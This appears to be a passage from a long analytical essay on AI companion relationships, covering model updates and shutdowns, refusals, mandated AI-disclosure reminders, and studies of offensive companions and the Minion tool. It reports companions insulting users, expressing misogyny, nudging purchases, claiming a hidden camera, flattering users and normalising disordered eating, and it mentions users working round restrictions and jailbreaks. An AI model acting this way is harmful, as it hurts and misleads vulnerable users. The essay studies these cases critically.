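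Persona instructions only partly make up for this. If the user has written "be affectionate and tease me", the old and new models may both comply and still sound like different people. Sometimes the provider also wants to change the companion's manner, as seems to have been the case with GPT-4o's flattery.

The chat history survives because the provider stores it as text, separately from the model. The new model can read as much of it as fits in the context window, and can then mention the wedding or the argument about the in-laws. It may even imitate the old replies for a while, because models tend to continue a text in the style they find there. But the new model's own style is different, so the imitation is imperfect.

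A filter, by contrast, can leave the model behind the replies unchanged. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes users who believed that their companion was "trapped behind the Safety Layer". If a filter is at work, they are roughly right, since the same model might answer as before if the company switched the filter off. But another user said that an upgrade of Claude had "possessed" their AI soulmate so that she "could not even speak to me as her anymore". If the upgrade replaced the model, as upgrades usually do, she was no longer there behind the replies, trying to speak. Users can't tell from the chat window which of these has happened, although a filter leaves much more hope of getting the companion back.

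### Whether it is still the same partner

The woman on Maoxiang had wondered whether her companion was "still himself" after an update. She told Chen and Hiniker that she barely talked to him for a while, because she also kept asking herself whether he genuinely liked her or was only programmed to seem so. Whether he liked her would be just as doubtful without an update. But whether he was the same depends partly on whether the company replaced the model and whether it carried over the stored memories. The company knows this, but she didn't, and she couldn't reliably tell from his behaviour, since replies vary even when nothing has changed.

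Suppose the company had told her that it had kept all the memories and replaced the model. She would know everything relevant about the technology but might still not know whether he was the same partner. That would depend on what she had valued in him. If it was their shared history, most of him would still be there. If it was the way he talked to her, the memories could make things worse, because someone else would seem to be using them. She couldn't leave the decision to him, because the new model would answer from the same memories and instructions as the old one and would probably tell her he was still himself either way.

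Users disagree about whether a companion survives a change of model. One person with an "entire AI family" in GPT-4o accepted that a GPT-5 version would have all the memories but said "they wouldn't be the same beings I made those memories with". Others believe that they can carry a companion's "essence" from one service to another in chat logs and character descriptions. One of them wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid". *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, 43 survey responses and interviews, treats recovering a companion as a regular task, alongside creating and maintaining one.

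Both remarks come from Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study of how people make sense of losing an AI companion. They started with 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums, used an AI model to pick out 86,551 that might be about an ending or a disruptive change, and analysed about 800 by hand. The figure of 86,551 is probably much too high. Two of the researchers read 500 random posts and judged 10% relevant, which would mean about 31,000 in the whole collection.

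Their main finding is that users' reactions depended less on what had technically happened than on how the users explained it. Those who blamed the platform tended to see the companion as intact and tried to rescue it, while those who thought the companion itself had changed or decided to leave rarely discussed ways of undoing it. This second group seems to have respected what they believed was the companion's own choice. Grief tended to be more intense the more a user described the companion as a person, with a name and a gender.

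Some users got stuck trying to repair their companions again and again. One kept archives of conversations, letters and memories and loaded them into a new chat each time, knowing that "she will glitch, and die again". Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that people who regard the loss as final are more likely to accept it and move on. This is less well supported because it conflicts with their summary table, which lists repeated fixing as a frequent response in all seven of the patterns they describe, including permanent loss and breakups that the user chose.

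### When a human partner changes

Human partners also change, but seldom overnight. A sudden change usually has a cause, such as an illness, an affair or a bereavement. The other partner knows what the person was like before and can ask what happened. The person lived through the change and can describe it, though the account may be incomplete or untrue.

Replika's users could also ask their companions about the change, but the companions had played no part in Luka's decision and could not reliably explain it unless Luka put an explanation into the text they worked from. Luka's staff did know, but Chang and colleagues found that several Reddit users complained they could not reach staff at companion companies. This complaint was especially common among Replika users. Some users eventually left a platform for this reason, though they did not give up on AI intimacy altogether. The philosopher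 Lange calls a provider's power to change one partner without answering to the other "unilateral relationship revision power".

The nearest human parallel may be a brain injury that affects personality more than memory. A wife may find that her husband remembers their whole marriage but has lost his humour and kindness, and feel that the man she married is gone. The users who spoke of lobotomies evidently meant something like this.

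Unlike a brain injury, a change to a companion can sometimes be reversed through protest. Both Luka and OpenAI restored at least part of what they had taken away after thousands of people lost the same thing at the same time and protested together. This gave users a power that abandoned spouses lack, but the chance that the next update would bring the partner back may also have made the loss harder to get over. Poonsiriwong and colleagues apply the psychologist Pauline Boss's concept of ambiguous loss, meaning a loss that a person can neither confirm nor rule out. The companion still answers, but the user may feel that their former partner is missing.

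Small changes can have a similar effect if the user has learned to expect them. The 18-year-old whose DeepSeek conversation disappeared told Chen and Hiniker that every update, and even a seemingly minor glitch, "could be a devastating blow to the bond between us". Human couples may also worry about drifting apart, but a phone notification doesn't usually prompt that worry.

### When the partner disappears

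A few months after the Replika affair, the companion app Soulmate shut down completely. Its users lost their partners entirely, so they didn't have to wonder whether a colder partner was still the same one. When Jaime Banks studied their reactions, users still wavered between three views of what had happened: a piece of technology had become obsolete, a relationship had ended, or someone had died. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who summarise the study, add that some users held digital funerals.

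The shutdown is hard to call a conflict, since the companion did nothing that a user could resent, but those who saw it as a breakup still felt that something had gone wrong between two parties. The loss also may not have been quite final. Someone whose husband has died can keep his letters but can't get a reply from him, whereas a user who has saved the chats can try to rebuild the companion elsewhere. One participant in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study said they had managed to partly "reincarnate" theirs on Gemini.

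Far larger services may also close. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in 2025. According to InoSMI's *Не удаляй меня!* (2026), a Russian translation of a Guardian article, the company filed for bankruptcy in mid-October 2026, and users on Reddit despaired at the thought of losing their characters. A bankruptcy filing does not necessarily end a service, but these users had even less influence over the company's creditors than Replika's users had over Luka.

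Sometimes the person who controls the companion is another user. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, interviewed 17 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI and found that character creators, as well as platforms and moderators, helped shape those relationships. A creator who rewrites or withdraws a published character can end strangers' relationships with it. The creator may simply have lost interest in the character, and may not know that anyone was in love with it.

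### Notice, old versions and planned endings

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose several ways to make such changes less harmful. Before an update, a provider would assess how users are likely to interpret it. It would run the old and new models side by side for a while, or use a "sunset mode", in which the companion mentions the coming change in conversation. Users could export their records in an open, readable format. How well these measures would work depends on why the provider is making the change.

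Advance notice is easy to give when a company is replacing a model on its own schedule. It lets users save their records and say goodbye, although negative posts about ChatGPT still rose from 20% to 33% after an update that OpenAI had advertised. Notice is harder to give when a regulator demands a quick change or a company discovers that its product is harming people. Even then, the company can explain the change afterwards. If Luka had said on the first day what it had removed and why, fewer users might have taken the refusals as a rejection by their partner.

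Keeping the old version available responds more directly to the #Keep4o protesters, who objected to having no choice. It costs money, because an old model needs computing hardware and maintenance even when few people use it. A more serious problem is that users may be attached to the trait the provider has good reason to change. A model that flatters people and agrees with them too readily can be pleasant company, and the people it serves worst may be among those who would keep it. On the other hand, adults accept a lot of flattery from each other, and a company that spent a year encouraging an attachment is in a weak position to call it unhealthy.

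Luka eventually made a compromise of this kind, letting existing users keep erotic roleplay but not offering it to new ones. This spares people who are already attached and prevents further attachments, but it doesn't address the Italian authority's concerns. The authority had criticised the lack of any way to check users' ages. An age check would have protected children more precisely than removing the feature for every adult, but it would have done little for emotionally vulnerable adults, the other group the authority named.

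Poonsiriwong and colleagues also want companions to be designed from the start with an ending. In their prototypes, the companion appears as a cloud, since clouds form and disperse. When the user has made progress, for instance by contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app suggests concluding the relationship, and the companion later says that their connection has "a beginning, a middle, and an end". The researchers support this design with their observation that users who ended the relationship themselves found closure more easily. But those users chose to leave when they were ready. A user whose companion suggests ending the relationship is more like someone whose partner is leaving, however kindly. The researchers have not yet tested the prototypes, and they acknowledge that some users have no human relationships to move on to.

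Exports are useful whatever the reason for the change, provided the company builds the feature before it runs into trouble. However, an exported file contains the companion's words but not the model that wrote them. To keep the model as well, a user would have to choose an openly published one and run it at home, where no provider can update it. That requires some technical skill and a powerful computer, and the companion would no longer improve unless the user changed it.

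## When the companion refuses or reminds the user that it is an AI

Replika's users saw their companions turn cold all at once in February 2023. A 23-year-old woman with a companion on Claude repeatedly goes through something similar on a smaller scale. She told Chen and Hiniker that whenever the safety restrictions become a little stricter, "we end up having another small argument".

The companion matters a great deal to her. She has struggled with depression and anxiety, which she hid from her friends because she knew they preferred her cheerful. She says his support has made her much better at taking her medication. They also had intimate conversations, but after one update he began to refuse them.

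Before the update, her companion had promised to love her forever and had told her what to say if a Claude ever became cold towards her: "You're not my Claude. My Claude will always love me". When he became cold, she told him he hadn't been like this before. He replied that he couldn't make such a promise because the company could "fine-tune my parameters at any time" and even switch off some of his neurons. She asked whether he was being dishonest now, and they began to argue.

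The line he had given her doesn't fit her accusation that he was dishonest. If the cold companion was not her Claude, he had never promised her anything. Calling him dishonest assumes he is the same partner and deceived her either then or now. People also tell a husband or wife "you're not the person I married", but they don't mean it literally. She had some reason to wonder whether her companion was literally a different one.

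### Why a model makes promises it cannot keep

Models learn to write partly from novels, songs and letters, which are full of lovers' promises, so "I'll love you forever" is a very natural continuation after months of affectionate messages. Companies also train their models to write replies that people like, and few people in love would prefer a promise that lasts only until the model is replaced. Nothing in this training checks whether the promise can be kept. The model doesn't control its future training, and a different model may be answering the user a year later, as happened to users of GPT-4o.

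People can't guarantee that they will love someone forever either, but a man who promises it tells his wife what he intends now and gives himself a reason to try when things get difficult. A model's promise can influence its later replies only as text that is still in the context window or stored memory, and a new restriction may outweigh it. The woman on Claude reminded her companion of what he had said, but it didn't help.

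The companion's explanation is weak evidence about what had happened. A company can fine-tune a model, which means training it further, but the companion could have written the same thing if the company had changed nothing. A model doesn't observe its own training or remember how it used to answer, so it can learn about an update only from text that someone gives it. The user had just told the companion that it had changed, and models tend to go along with such complaints. Researchers can switch off parts of a model, such as neurons, in experiments, but companies usually make a model refuse things through more training, new instructions or a filter.

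The woman's explanation for the coldness is also uncertain. She blamed a rise in the "AI Safety Level", but Anthropic has used that term for safeguards against catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and these have little to do with romance. She noticed the coldness several times, so something probably changed, but it may have been a new model or revised instructions.

### Where refusals come from

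Providers write policies for how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) quotes an OpenAI policy against models that "proactively" escalate emotional closeness, and an Anthropic policy to keep models from "possessing human attributes". Policies like these leave a lot to the model's judgement. The word "proactively" suggests that a companion shouldn't declare love first, but doesn't settle how it should respond when the user does.

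The 18-year-old woman on DeepSeek, who later lost part of her chat history, had this problem at the start of the relationship. When she first told her companion that she loved him, he turned her down gently with remarks such as "You should love someone in the real world". He kept refusing for three or four days as she continued to tell him how she felt. He said yes after she told him that this was really hurting her, and that she could accept it if he didn't feel the same way.

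The user thought her companion might have realised that pushing her away was making things worse. But training gives a model tendencies rather than fixed rules, so it can refuse one day and agree another without having changed its mind. The same companion later told her that if he had a body, he could build "a solid financial foundation for our future". A human partner who went that quickly from sending her away to planning their finances would be expected to explain the change.

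When a filter replaces a reply with a standard notice, as on Replika, users can at least recognise that the notice comes from the company. A refusal the model learned in training comes in the companion's usual voice, with its pet names, so it may hurt more.

Some refusals probably have nothing to do with safety. A 24-year-old man told his companion on CrushOn AI about being bullied by a classmate, and the companion replied that he wasn't interested in talking about it. No sensible restriction would require that answer. The companion may have had an aloof persona, or the model may just have produced a bad reply.

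Providers also change their minds about what to allow. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would support mature content for adults who had verified their age. It abandoned the plan in March 2026. Lee and colleagues attribute the decision partly to worries about emotional over-attachment and psychosis.

### Reminders and the laws that require them

A 24-year-old man's ChatGPT companion sometimes mentioned that she was an AI, which upset him. He told Chen and Hiniker that it "feels really bad" to be reminded of this partway through a conversation. He had always known she was an AI, but for a while he hadn't been thinking about it.

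Some lawmakers want reminders to interrupt users as this one interrupted the man. Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, as saying that a reminder interrupts the process of "developing feelings and emotional attachment" to an AI.

New York's AI companion law has been in force since November 2025. Its section on reminders, *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025), requires a companion's operator to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The operator has to do so at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Mitrani, in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, gives the maximum penalty as $15,000 a day.

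An earlier version of California's bill had the same rule, with reminders every three hours for all users, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires these reminders only for users the operator knows are minors. Operators must tell adults that the companion is an AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. Someone who chose a chatbot, named it and wrote its personality would be hard to mislead in this way.

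China's rules for AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, the two-hourly reminder applies to anyone who keeps chatting for that long, and users who show signs of dependence must get a separate, more prominent reminder that the content comes from an AI. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead presents the two-hourly reminder as a measure for users who show signs of dependence.

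| | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Notice at the start and every three hours | The same, with a ban on "unsafe" features from January 2027 |
| California | Notice if a reasonable person would be misled | Notice, and a reminder every three hours to take a break |
| China | Notice, a reminder of time spent every two hours, and pop-ups or similar on signs of dependence | No virtual partners |

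The rules for children are still getting stricter. New York will ban chatbot features for under-18s that include pretending to be human and building emotional dependency, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, adds that providers will have to verify users' ages, so the law will probably affect adults too. In September 2026, California added independent audits and yearly assessments of the risks to children, and Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, mentions limits on chatbot sessions.

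None of these laws forbids adults from having an AI partner. When a companion tells an adult to love someone in the real world, that is usually the provider's choice, although the law may encourage it. The Chinese measures also prohibit providers from catering excessively to users and inducing emotional dependency, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports. A cautious company could easily conclude that its model should discourage declarations of love. But the measures can't have required the refusals on DeepSeek, because the woman's relationship was at least six months old when she spoke to the researchers in spring or summer 2026 and so began before the measures took effect.

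It is also unclear how far the rules apply to general chatbots. California exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, which would seem to leave ChatGPT covered. China exempts work assistants and question-answering services that don't offer ongoing emotional interaction. A service might reasonably claim to be one of these even if thousands of its users are in love with it.

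The laws mostly leave open who should deliver the message. New York accepts spoken or written notices, and China lets providers remind users of time spent through a pop-up or in dialogue. The choice probably matters a lot to users, because a pop-up is an interruption by the company, whereas a companion who says "remember, I'm only an AI" seems to be stepping back from the relationship herself. The pop-up would presumably hurt less, but it may be easier to ignore.

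### The partner and the company

Lee and colleagues studied how users divide responsibility between the companion and the company. *Large Language Lovers* is evidently another version of *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, since both use the same unusual combination of Reddit comments, survey answers and interviews. The researchers became interested after seeing the protests against GPT-5 and collected their data between October and December 2025.

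The researchers gathered 2,464 posts and 39,403 comments from a Reddit community for people with AI partners, most of them on ChatGPT. Their survey received 502 responses, but they kept only 43 after removing spam and answers that seemed implausible. They also interviewed 13 people, 11 of them women, whose relationships had lasted between four and 28 months. None of the 13 said they had set out to find a romantic partner. Several had first used the AI for job applications, work advice or creative writing.

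Lee and colleagues distinguish a companion's agency, which is the user's perception of its capacity to act intentionally, from its autonomy, which is the freedom the platform gives it to do so. Many users see a restricted companion as having plenty of agency but little autonomy, much like a prisoner. They described theirs as "censored" or "silenced", and generally regarded changes to the model as something done to the companion from outside.

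This makes sense if the companion is separate from the service, and all but one of the interviewees treated the platform as a channel through which their companion reached them. The exception was Renee Nighswonger, who has built AI companions for other people and whose own companion is simply Claude. If the companion is Claude itself, the company can't be silencing a separate companion when Claude refuses.

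People disagreed about how much agency a companion had to be silenced. Some said their companion made its own decisions or had a sense of self as complex as any person's. Those who knew more about the technology tended to describe patterns the model had learned from its training data. Anina Lampret, a family therapist, loves her companion "even knowing that he's not human and he doesn't love me back", so a reminder every three hours that he is an AI would tell her nothing new.

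Users welcomed disagreement when it seemed to come from the companion, but resented refusals they attributed to the company. Several described being "called out" by their companion as a milestone in the relationship, and some found a companion more authentic when it showed anger at them for questioning its agency.

Users tend to attribute warm replies, such as "I'll love you forever", to the partner and cold ones to the company, though the company trained the model to write both. This is partly justified when a filter has blocked something the model wrote, but when the model was trained to refuse, no reply was blocked. Users also find it hard to keep the partner and the company separate during a conversation. The woman on Claude blamed the safety level for the change, but she still argued with her companion about it.

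The survey respondents said that they themselves influenced their relationships most, followed by the companion, the company, the online community and their social circle. The difference between the companion and the company was not statistically significant. With only 43 respondents, that doesn't show that the two were equally important, but it is striking that the company came close to the companion, since human couples would be unlikely to rate a company almost as influential as their partner.

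About a third of the Reddit discussion was about model changes and how to cope with them. That share is probably higher than usual, because the researchers collected the posts within months of a very unpopular update.

### When a person says no

Suppose the woman on DeepSeek had confessed her love to a male friend, and he had told her to find someone else. She would have learned something about what he wanted, even if he was too kind to give his real reasons. If he had then agreed after four days of pleading, she might have worried that he was acting out of pity.

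She treated her companion's refusal with the same consideration, saying that she could accept it if he didn't feel the same way. But the refusal mostly reflected how DeepSeek had trained its model, and his yes was no better evidence of love. This may be some comfort to people whose companions reject them, though it also removes most of the satisfaction of being accepted.

Someone might object that human refusals have outside causes too. A woman may not want sex before marriage because of what her parents and church taught her, and we still regard the refusal as hers. By the same reasoning, a model could have values of its own that it learned in training.

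I think the objection has some force, but the woman can reflect on what her church taught her and reject it. Her refusal fits with other things she does, and her church can't change it overnight. A companion that promises lasting love and then turns cold after an update doesn't meet these conditions very well. A model that gave the same answer for years, for reasons that also guided its other behaviour, would have a better claim to be expressing its own will.

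A closer comparison is a therapist turning down a patient, because professional rules forbid the relationship whatever either of them feels. The patient may think the therapist would say yes if the rules allowed it, but the therapist can truthfully say whether he would, and he probably agrees with the rule anyway. A companion can't reliably say what it would do without its restrictions, so the user can go on believing that it loves her but isn't allowed to say so. Restrictions meant to weaken her attachment might then strengthen it, by making her feel united with the companion against them.

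Some users get round the restrictions. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees objected to jailbreaks, which make a model ignore its restrictions, because using one would be like "trying to hack it". The interviewee did try gentler ways to avoid triggering the restrictions, and apparently saw these as morally different from jailbreaks.

### Whether refusals and reminders help

The worry behind the restrictions is reasonable. The man with the companion on CrushOn AI said that when he feels down, "I start thinking that he's a real person". Another of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees was cycling home in tears one night when he thought he heard something and stopped to look for his ChatGPT companion, in case she had come into the real world. Both men knew what a chatbot was, but people can lose sight of what they know when they are upset, so a reminder might still have helped them.

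But they are also the people a cold reply could hurt most. Lee and colleagues' participants often said that abrupt redirections caused them distress or even grief. One felt "made fun of" for oversharing. A companion that turns away someone with depression may protect her from depending on it too much, or may take away the one place where she felt able to be honest. The woman on Claude was quarrelling with the partner who reminded her to take her medication, though she did not say that the quarrels had affected whether she took it.

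Several interviewees suspected that companies impose restrictions mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Fear of lawsuits is probably part of the reason. California lets people sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that injures them, and Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. A company can fear lawsuits and also be right that some users need protection.

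Lee and colleagues doubt that restricting companionship is the best approach, because their participants rarely ended a relationship over restrictions and instead looked for ways to continue, with some moving to other services. This is a useful warning, but the study recruited people from companion communities and required survey respondents to have been in a relationship for at least two months. Someone who confessed her love to a chatbot, was told to find a real person, and did so would not have appeared in the study or in Chen and Hiniker's sample. Restrictions could therefore discourage many people at the beginning even if they fail with almost everyone in these studies.

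Neither study tested reminders by giving them to some users and not to others. Such an experiment would need to run for months and measure more than time spent on the app, because reminders might reduce use while making people lonelier, or upset them briefly and do them good later. They may also do nothing, since people get used to messages that appear every three hours. For now, lawmakers have a plausible theory, and the evidence against it is mostly people saying that reminders feel bad, which doesn't rule out that they work.

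Some users liked their companion to be less warm. One survey respondent was pleased that, after the move to GPT-5, her companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". Two of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees wanted companies to do more. One of them, a 21-year-old woman on Character.AI, had chosen a companion that another user had based on a character in a book. She hadn't read the book, so his possessive behaviour surprised her, and she hoped companies would have "some sort of filter for what the bots say".

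The other woman, also 21, had a Replika companion and wanted help spending less time on her. Neither woman asked for a companion that refuses to love its user or keeps mentioning that it is an AI. A company could filter abusive remarks and offer time limits without making the companion do either.

Even a reminder about time might not have helped the woman on Replika much, because her trouble began before she opened the app, when she should have been studying but was thinking about texting her companion. She dealt with it by putting her phone in a drawer. The closest equivalent a provider could offer is a lock that she sets herself, for hours she chooses, and that the companion can't talk her out of.

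## When the companion says something offensive or harmful

*User-Driven Value Alignment* (Fan, Pei and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with people about offensive or harmful remarks by AI companions. One user who had just been bullied turned to a companion for comfort, and it replied that fat girls in high school are nobodies. The user said the companion "behaved exactly like the other bullies at school".

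The woman using Claude wanted fewer restrictions on her companion, but this user would have benefited from more. A quarrel over such a remark is a value conflict, a conflict over what is right or acceptable. Someone whose companion insults fat people usually wants it to see that this is wrong, which is asking much more of a model than wanting it to remember a birthday it forgot.

### What users complain about

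In *Minion*, Fan, Su and colleagues (2024) collected 151 complaints about AI companions from Reddit, TikTok and four Chinese platforms, dating from January 2023 to August 2024. They excluded five that had nothing to do with values and sorted the other 146 by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. The largest group, with 37 posts, concerned universalism, which includes equality and social justice. Conformity, which here means not harming others or breaking social norms, had 25 posts, power had 23 and security had 21. The other six values had 40 posts in total.

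One user told a companion that she was a lesbian and that everyone should be accepted for who they are, and the companion replied that it would be better if she tried being bisexual. Another companion asked a user why they didn't work overtime to get promoted, and the user replied, "You're suddenly really gross right now". A third unplugged the television while its user was engrossed in a horror film, and yelled when the user objected.

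Some of these posts fit the scheme only loosely. In one of the security cases, a user played a patient with an injured hand, and the companion, playing the nurse, kept asking questions instead of treating the wound. That may be a conflict about safety, or the model may just have played the role badly. The researchers' search terms also included "discrimination" and "hate", so we can't use the 146 posts to estimate what share of all quarrels are about values.

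The interview study started from a similar collection of 77 posts, chosen because they described discrimination. Misogyny came up in 48 and bias against LGBTQ+ people in 30. Others were about looks, disability, race or money. One companion called its user a commoner and added that "even my dog eats Kobe beef". Fan and colleagues suspect that misogyny was the most common complaint partly because most of the people complaining were women.

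### Where the remarks come from

Some of the human writing that models learn from is cruel. One interviewee thought a companion had learned the language of "pick-up artists", men who teach each other to manipulate women. Companies train their models not to write like this, but the training works less well when a model is playing an unpleasant character than when it is helping someone with a spreadsheet, where it works fairly well.

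On apps where people publish characters, that persona often comes from another user. A "domineering CEO" or a "playboy" is meant to be arrogant, and the model fills in the details from arrogant men in the stories it has learned from. One interviewee, who wanted to know what being rich was like, chatted with a "rich lady" character who loved them. When they casually asked what she thought of poor people, she answered harshly. The interviewee was playing an emperor in the chat but was poor in real life, and felt disheartened.

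A companion can say something offensive even if its persona doesn't mention any prejudice. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of companions with a racial identity, cites work by Wei and colleagues, who found that character platforms often produce unsafe replies and that these replies vary with the character's demographics.

The tone of the chat also matters, because the reply that best fits a run of angry messages is usually another angry one. An offensive remark can come back even after the user has rewritten the persona, because the old insults are still in the chat for the model to imitate.

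Users explain this behavior in different ways. All 20 interviewees sometimes thought of the companion as a baby that bad company could corrupt, 17 as a machine, and 11 as a "cosplayer" acting a part. I think the cosplayer theory is closest to the truth for role-play apps.

The baby theory is mostly wrong in the short run, because one person's chat doesn't usually change the model that others talk to. But providers can train later models on users' chats and ratings, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay started posting racist messages soon after Twitter users began talking to it.

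### How common harmful behaviour is

In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied screenshots of conversations, which are better evidence than complaints alone. They collected 35,390 excerpts posted by 10,149 users to a Replika forum between March 2017 and March 2023. Two researchers read 2,000 of the excerpts and identified 13 kinds of harmful behaviour in six categories. OpenAI's GPT-4o then sorted the rest.

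| Category | Share of harmful cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Suggested robbing a bank "just for fun" |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Changed the subject when a user's daughter had been bullied |
| False information | 18.7% | Took the French Open for a golf tournament |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Told a user "You're a failure" |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Offered to help a user drink too much |
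| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Claimed to have used a hidden camera in someone's house |

Overall, 29% of the excerpts counted as harmful. The researchers found harm in only 23% of the 2,000 they read themselves, so GPT-4o probably labeled excerpts as harmful more readily than they did. Neither figure measures how often a Replika hurt its user, because people post the conversations that shocked or amused them. Some users also tried to provoke their Replika. In one popular challenge, they handed it a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do.

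"Relational transgression" means breaking the spoken or unspoken rules of a relationship. In half of these cases, the transgression was disregard, where the companion ignored or dismissed the user's feelings. The rest were control, manipulation (such as nudging users to buy virtual clothes) and infidelity. One user wrote, "My Replika cheated on me and she liked it". Possessiveness, which overlaps with control, and sexual harassment, which made up nearly half of the harassment category, each raise separate problems.

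Cases of disregard are probably the least like their human counterparts. The user whose daughter had been bullied got the reply "Oh, it's Monday. Back to work, huh?" A husband who answered like that would either not be listening or not care. A Replika of those years had most likely failed to keep track of the conversation, which is closer to incompetence than to indifference, but the user was just as angry.

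All of this describes old models. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested a later version of Replika, probably in 2025. A model played nine vulnerable users, with conditions such as depression, an eating disorder or post-traumatic stress, and sent the app 1,674 messages across 25 risky scenarios. A model also judged the replies and rated 15.2% of them harmful. The figure was 62.5% in scenarios where someone with an eating disorder was trying to make up for having eaten.

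These rates aren't comparable with the older ones because the scenarios were meant to be dangerous. The kind of harm is more informative. Anger and disgust each appeared in fewer than 1% of Replika's replies, but the app often mirrored or normalised the unsafe things the simulated user had said. In a supplementary test, Character.AI similarly tended to go along with the user's feelings. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a "perpetrator", a companion that starts the harm, from an "enabler", which goes along with what the user has started. The later Replika looks much more like an enabler.

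A companion that acts as an enabler rarely causes a conflict, because someone who hears that skipping meals is fine has no reason to argue. The worst replies may therefore never show up in a collection of complaints. Tests can miss them too. Juneja and Lomidze point out that chatbot safety tests typically check single replies, although people talk to companions at length. Their own test and *CompanionSafe* (2026) both evaluate conversations with many turns.

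### How users try to correct a companion

All 20 people in the interview study had tried to talk a companion out of its prejudices. They had used companions for at least six months and five hours a week. Fan and colleagues watched them try again during the interview.

Some people used the app's controls to go back to an earlier point in the chat, ask for a new reply, give the old one a low rating, or write the companion's next line themselves, for example "I'm sorry, I know I was wrong". Writing the companion's line can work because the model imitates earlier lines in the chat, but it means that people write the apology they were owed.

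Going back has a drawback too, because it erases everything after that point. One woman, who had held a virtual wedding with her companion, asked whether anyone would make a boyfriend forget months of memories over something he said in anger. Another user found that the improvement never lasted and thought they might one day give up on the companion from exhaustion.

Others argued with the companion. Eleven reasoned with it like a teacher or parent, six tried to win it over by being gentle, and seven got angry. Interviewees generally thought that reasoning and gentleness had the longest-lasting effects. Anger was risky. Two people argued for hours without changing anything and felt much worse afterwards, and a third won the argument but was still indignant.

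The remaining methods change the companion's role or step outside it. Eight people edited the character's settings, and one reported fewer offensive remarks after adding that the character respected women. Some borrowed a convention from role-play forums, writing "OOC" (out of character) in brackets to speak to the other player instead of the character. The companion usually apologized quickly, but the character's prejudice tended to return when the story resumed.

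One interviewee felt that a character's introduction and opening lines at first made up about 80% of his personality and her own messages 20%. After a long run of gentle conversation, she felt the proportions had reversed, and he seldom said anything discriminatory. But the correction didn't carry over when she opened the same character from a new account, and the discriminatory remarks came back.

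Her percentages are guesses, but the pattern is what one would expect. The persona instructions stay the same length while the chat grows, so gentle conversation makes up more and more of the text the model is continuing. A new account starts with only the persona instructions. The old chat would presumably revert to the persona too once her gentle messages dropped out of the context window, unless newer ones were just as gentle.

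### Minion, a tool for arguing back

Fan and colleagues built Minion for people who don't have this experience. It is a browser extension that puts a yellow help button on Character.AI and Talkie, another app with user-made characters. When the user clicks the button, Minion:

1. reads the character's introduction and the whole chat from the page;
2. sends them to GPT-4o, with the definition of a strategy and some sample replies;
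3. shows four suggested replies, without naming the strategies behind them.

The user can send one of the four suggestions or write something else. Two always use strategies from conflict research, and the other two use strategies from the interview study. The strategies from conflict research come from a theory of negotiation in which people settle disputes by appealing to interests, rights or power.

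| Strategy | Origin | What the reply does | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason and preach | Users | Explains why the remark is wrong | 198 |
| Proposal | Research | Suggests a concrete solution | 177 |
| Interests | Research | Looks for common ground | 136 |
| Gentle persuasion | Users | Asks kindly, or admits to being hurt | 118 |
| Rights | Research | Appeals to a rule or an agreement | 114 |
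| Anger expression | Users | Protests and demands an apology | 73 |
| Power | Research | Threatens, for instance with a breakup | 62 |
| Out of character | Users | Steps outside the story and asks for a change | 41 |

The researchers illustrate this with Amy, whose companion Alex tells her that girls shouldn't dress so provocatively. Amy picks a suggested reply in which she offers to dress "a bit more conservatively" while keeping her style. Alex softens, and some messages later he writes, "Fine, wear what you want". This is an odd example to promote the tool with, because the reconciliation started when Amy gave ground to a controlling boyfriend.

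For the trial, the researchers turned the complaints they had collected into 40 characters, each with an opening that provoked a conflict. Over one week, 22 people aged 19 to 38 had 274 conversations with these characters and were paid $2 for each conversation. Participants judged for themselves whether they had settled the conflict, using four suggested criteria: the companion brought its behaviour into line with the participant's values, it apologised, it expressed respect for those values, and the participant did not have to change their own. Participants judged that they had settled 258 of the conflicts, or 94%.

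That number is weaker evidence for Minion than it sounds, because nobody held the same conversations without the tool. Participants sent an average of about 12 messages per conversation, and only three or four of these came from Minion. The characters were also scripted and new to the participants, whereas the people in the interviews were fighting with companions they had known for months. And the researchers counted a conflict as settled if the companion gave way at the time, whatever it might say later.

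In ten of the 16 failures, the companion would not change its position, and five of those were about contempt for the poor. Three conversations failed because the companion got stuck repeating itself, including one playing a racist who kept writing variations on "I can't accept". In two, Character.AI's filter blocked the replies. The last participant gave up after the companion admitted to cheating, because they saw no point in staying with someone like that.

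The researchers noticed that stepping out of character helped every time, but participants rarely did it. They seem to have preferred winning the argument inside the story to stopping it.

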